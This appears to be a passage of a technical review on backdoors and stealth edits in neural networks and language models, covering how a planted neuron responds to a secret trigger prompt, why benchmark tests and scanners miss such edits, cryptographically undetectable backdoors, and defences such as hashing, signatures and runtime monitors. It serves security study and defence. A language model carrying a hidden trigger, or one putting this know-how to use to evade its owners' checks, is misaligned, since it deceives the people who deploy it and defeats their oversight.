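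A third option is to make triggers harder to compute. The attacker in these experiments relied on gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would change the network's features. Gradient obfuscation hides or scrambles this information, and Tyukin and colleagues suggest combining it with randomization. They also cite the main evidence against it, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which examined nine defences against adversarial examples, all from one leading conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly. Where a defence contained a step with no usable gradient, they used a smooth approximation of that step to calculate the gradient, and where it added randomness, they averaged over many random draws.

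Breaking defences also takes less human labour than it used to. Carlini et al., in *AutoAdvExBench*, found that their strongest combination of AI agents could break 37% of real-world defences against adversarial examples without human help. The models they tested included Claude Opus 4, from 2025, so newer agents can probably break more. An insider may not need to break the defence at all, since they could look for the trigger on a copy of the model made before the owner added the defence.

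The last proposal is to hash the network. A hash function turns the model's weights into a short code that changes if any weight changes, so the owner can compare the running model's code with that of a trusted original. This defence works equally well against an added neuron and an overwritten one, regardless of the dimension of the latent space, the trigger or the length of the validation list.

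Hashing works only if the owner starts with a trusted original. If a member of the development team plants the neuron before release, or a contractor delivers a model already altered, the owner computes the reference code from the altered model and every later check will pass. Hashing also flags every legitimate update, so someone has to approve each new version and its reference code.

Tyukin and colleagues recommend hashing the model repeatedly while it runs, and later research on hardware attacks supports this. Rowhammer is a technique that flips bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* that flipping one bit of a full-precision network this way is enough to plant a backdoor. A check at download would miss this change, because the file was still intact when the owner loaded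 it.

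## Language models, backdoors and the security of shared models, 2024 to 2026

The attacks on image classifiers adjusted pixels until a picture's feature vector came close to the point the attacker wanted. Prompts can't be adjusted this way because they are sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words), and nothing lies halfway between one token and another. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stealth edits to large language models* that prompts also lack a suitable measure of distance. Their team, which included Tyukin, Higham, Gorban and Bastounis, therefore reversed the order of the attack. The attacker first picks a prompt, then runs the model to get the prompt's feature vector, and fits a neuron to that vector.

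The new theorems do not need the reachability condition, the weakest point of the 2023 theorems, because the trigger is a real prompt from the start. The earlier proofs also depended on a random direction in the latent space. In the new ones, the randomness comes either from the prompts that other people type or from the attacker's choice among many possible wordings of the trigger.

### Intrinsic dimension

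A language model's feature vectors have thousands of coordinates, but the attack depends on how easily planes separate them. Sutton and colleagues measure this by the intrinsic dimension. Draw two feature vectors x and y independently from the same distribution. For a threshold δ, the intrinsic dimension is

n = −1 − log₂ P[(x − y, y) ≥ δ].

At δ = 0, the condition in brackets means that the standard plane through y does not separate y from x. For points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball, this happens with probability 1/2ᵈ⁺¹, the figure from the 2018 paper on correctors, and the formula gives n = d. If one pair in 1,024 is not separated, n is 9, however many coordinates the vectors have.

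The main theorem concerns a fixed trigger and a prompt drawn at random from some source, such as ordinary user traffic. The prompt sets off the planted neuron with probability at most

2^(−(1+n)/2),

where n is the intrinsic dimension of the prompts' feature vectors at a threshold slightly below zero. For n = 30 this is 2^(−15.5), or about 2 in 100,000.

The square root implicit in this formula comes from considering prompts in pairs. Language models rescale their feature vectors so that the vectors lie, in effect, on a sphere, and the neuron responds only inside a small cap around the trigger. With the researchers' settings, the simplest version of the cap extends about 6° from its centre. Let q be the probability that a random prompt lands in the cap. Two independent prompts both land there with probability q², and if they do, they must be close to each other. By the definition of n, a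 pair is that close with probability at most 2^(−(1+n)). So q² is at most 2^(−(1+n)), and q is at most 2^(−(1+n)/2).

A second theorem covers a trigger that the attacker draws at random, for example by adding typing errors to an ordinary question or putting an unrelated sentence in front of it. The probability that any fixed test prompt activates the neuron has the same upper bound, except that n now describes the spread of the possible triggers. This theorem is closer to the 2023 results because it holds however the owner chose the test prompts, provided the owner didn't know the trigger.

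The value n = 30 is an illustration. In one layer of the language model GPT-J, the researchers measured n = 16.7, even after recentring the vectors to improve separation. The bound is then about 2 in 1,000, so an owner who ran about 320 random prompts could have an even chance of setting off the neuron. At n = 30, the owner would need at least 32,000 prompts for the same chance. The guarantee for a real model can therefore be rather weak, and the case for the attack depends more on the experiments.

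### Easy to repair, easy to tamper with

Sutton and colleagues tested three models: Llama 3 8B, GPT-J, and Mamba 1.4B, which has a different architecture from the other two. The prompts came from two collections of factual statements and questions. To test repairs, they took 1,000 prompts from each collection that a model had answered wrongly and corrected the answers one at a time. To test attacks, they added typing errors to 500 prompts from each collection. They also tested two kinds of unexpected opening sentence, using 300 prompts from each collection for each kind.

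In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompt set off a planted neuron. Edits worked best about halfway through the network, where the intrinsic dimension was highest, and were less selective in early layers, where it was low. In a separate test on varied documents, the researchers built detectors for 1,000 edits and ran more than 8,600 texts through GPT-J and 9,710 through Llama. None of the texts set off a detector.

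They also compared an unedited GPT-J with three edited copies and with a copy in which they had only switched off the neuron that the edits replaced. On a small science test, accuracy fell from 48.90% to 48.44% in all four altered copies, so removing the old neuron caused the whole loss. On several other tests the scores were identical to four decimal places. An owner who relied on benchmark scores would almost certainly have missed the edits.

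The researchers also used an extra block of neurons to make 10,000 corrections at once in each of the three models, and at least 99.8% of them worked in every model. The block responded to none of the Wikipedia text they tried and to fewer than one in 1,000 of the other factual prompts.

The paper's central claim is that a high intrinsic dimension makes a model both easy to repair and easy to tamper with. The mathematics supports this directly, because the same theorem covers both. The paper also claims that all families of modern language models are vulnerable, which goes beyond its evidence from three models with at most 8 billion parameters. The experiments also did not cover what happens to a planted neuron if someone later fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new data), which is common with shared models.

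The same selectivity can protect a model's owner. In their work on marking vision models, Sutton and colleagues also describe a lock that spoils a model's output unless the user inserts a small secret patch into a corner of the image. A neuron that detects the patch turns the interference off. Adding a lock requires no retraining, so a company could give each customer a copy with a different one. The paper's bounds on false alarms also apply to stealth attacks.

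### A stronger meaning of "undetectable"

In the theorems on stealth attacks, the owner tests the model only by running it on chosen inputs, whereas cryptographers allow the owner any test that a computer can finish in a reasonable time. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key with which it can slightly alter any application so that the classifier approves it. This backdoor works on every input, while a stealth attack controls the answer to one trigger.

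The paper has two main results. The first applies to any classifier and hides the backdoor from an owner who can only submit inputs and read outputs. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even if the owner chooses each test after seeing the earlier answers. Someone who read the model's weights might notice the signature check, but still could not trigger the backdoor.

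The second result holds even when the owner has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random features. The firm follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling the tampered model from an untampered one would require an efficient solution to problems that cryptographers believe to be hard, such as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in high dimension).

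Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, show that in one of this second result's two constructions, an outsider without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that work better than the firm's own. Their own backdoor gives the key holder a provable advantage and is undetectable, up to a small statistical error, even to an owner with unlimited computing power. But it requires a network whose first layer is a fixed random matrix, and it has a different effect, which is to let the key holder find very different inputs to which the model gives almost the same output.

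| Result | Models covered | Who cannot detect the change | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth attack, 2023 | Networks with a reachable trigger | An owner who runs a fixed list of inputs chosen without knowledge of the trigger | Sufficient accuracy and dimension |
| Sutton and colleagues | Language models | An owner who runs random prompts, or any fixed prompts if the trigger is random | High intrinsic dimension |
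| Goldwasser and colleagues, first result | Any classifier | Anyone with realistic computing power who sees only inputs and outputs | Secure digital signatures |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, second result | Two kinds of one-hidden-layer network | Anyone with realistic computing power, even with the weights | Hardness of certain mathematical problems |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Anyone, even with the weights and unlimited computing power | Restrictions on the later layers and the inputs |

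The stealth-attack theorems guarantee the weakest secrecy, but they need no unproved cryptographic assumption and apply to models that have already been trained. The gap in applicability is narrowing, because Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended provable secrecy to ordinary pretrained image classifiers. Their method lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points, a loss that an owner who knew the original accuracy could notice.

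### Defence in theory

How an attacker plants a backdoor affects whether a defender can learn to recognise its triggers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose secret rule for recognising triggers enters a model only through the labels of poisoned training data. If training can teach the model this rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would therefore also be too hard for the attacker to install. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this.

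Kaneko's proof gives a model's owner little assurance against a stealth attack. It explicitly excludes attackers who write directly to the weights, as a stealth attacker does. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, which an owner looking for a single secret prompt does not have.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies attacks that must work for a randomly chosen trigger, which is similar to what the stealth-attack theorems assume. If computing power is unlimited, defending a class of models is as hard as learning it. Under realistic limits, defence is easier than learning for some classes, but impossible for classes rich enough to include programs written to conceal how they work.

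Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that an owner can disarm a backdoor without finding it, under certain assumptions about the task the model is learning. Their methods either clean the whole model or, with less work, correct its answers on particular inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) analyse a simpler method, which adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers. It works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's alteration to the input, so an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger alteration.

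Language models may allow a crude version of this. In the tests with typing errors, Sutton and colleagues discarded any trigger whose correctly spelled version also activated the neuron, so correcting the spelling of a prompt before it reached the model should have disabled most of the remaining triggers. The researchers didn't test spelling correction, and it wouldn't work against an unusual but correctly spelled opening sentence.

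### Scanners and signatures

In February 2026 Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner tries to extract poisoned training examples that the model has memorised. It then looks for recurring phrases in them and ranks these as possible triggers by their effects on the model's outputs and internal attention. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The tests covered models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In a harder task involving insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models tested.

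An attacker who makes a stealth edit never trains the model on poisoned examples, so the scanner's first step would find none to extract.

A more promising approach is to compare a suspect model's weights with those of a trusted original, which exposes even a single changed neuron. This is harder when the suspect is a fine-tuned version of the original, because ordinary training may have changed most of the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly the weight changes act on each token in the vocabulary and compares the result with that for a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same original. In tests on two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method failed on all eight models that the attacker had trained to evade it, and their backdoors still worked perfectly.

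Khilar's method also seems poorly suited to detecting stealth edits. It examines the early layers for unusual individual tokens, while a stealth edit works best in the middle of the network and responds to the feature vector of a whole prompt. Model size is another difficulty. Khilar cites a detector that used only the weights and perfectly separated clean from poisoned add-ons for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but its score fell to 0.65 at 7 billion parameters (0.5 is no better than guessing).

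Monitoring a model while it runs avoids having to guess the trigger in advance. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that internal features separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, though the researchers already knew the triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes monitors that detected when a model was about to misbehave without knowing the trigger, but again in models that researchers had backdoored deliberately. Such a monitor could stop a stealth attack only if the planted answer looked like misbehaviour, and a wrong price or a false fact might not.

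False alarms limit the use of scanners to screen models before installation. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tried a scanner on 22 model files, five of which contained backdoors. It labelled four of the five as backdoored and the fifth as "suspicious", along with all 17 clean files. Such a tool can help an investigator decide which files to examine first, but it can't certify that a model is safe to install.

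Digital signatures on model files extend the hashing defence from one owner to a chain of suppliers, because a user can check that a file came from a named publisher and that nobody has changed it since. This would catch a stranger who edited a popular model and uploaded the copy under the publisher's name. Tanveer notes, however, that knowing a file's source doesn't establish how the model behaves. Neither signing nor hashing protects against an insider who alters the model before release. Fine-tuning produces a new file, which needs a signature from whoever fine-tuned the model, so the user has to trust that person as well.

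### Sharing and regulation

Sutton and colleagues conclude that people should treat the widespread sharing of unauditable language models "tweaked and tuned by unknown parties" as a security risk. Anyone who uses such a model has to trust every person and computer that has had access to its weights. The damage could be severe if the model can run code or write to a database, since one planted answer could then trigger either action.

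Such models spread easily. Choudhary and colleagues note that anyone can publish a model on the sharing site Hugging Face without restriction, and others can download it immediately. However, open weights have the advantage that users can compare them with a trusted copy. Customers of a closed model can only test it by submitting prompts, and the theorems show that this kind of test is weak.

In their survey, an undated manuscript that cites work from 2025, Bastounis and colleagues argue that laws requiring reliable AI in general terms, without numbers, must take account of the inevitability results. They give the example of the EU's AI Act, quoting the amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. That text requires high-risk systems, such as those used in healthcare or law enforcement, to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter the systems' behaviour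 or outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities.

The quoted requirement sets no level of resilience and no method for demonstrating it. The theorems on stealth attacks would give a regulator good reason to reject a pass on a secret test list as evidence of resilience. The wording also may not cover these attacks, since an employee or contractor with permission to edit the model is not obviously an unauthorised third party. Records of who changed the weights, and independent checks of those records, would address that threat more directly than a general demand for resilience.

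The survey by Bastounis and colleagues deals mainly with image classifiers, and they acknowledge a gap between rigorous results and practical computation. They expect future theorems to rest on assumptions that are easier to check, and give intrinsic dimension as an example. A regulator could ask a developer to measure it, but it is unclear what value the regulator should want, because a lower intrinsic dimension would make the model harder to tamper with and also harder to repair.
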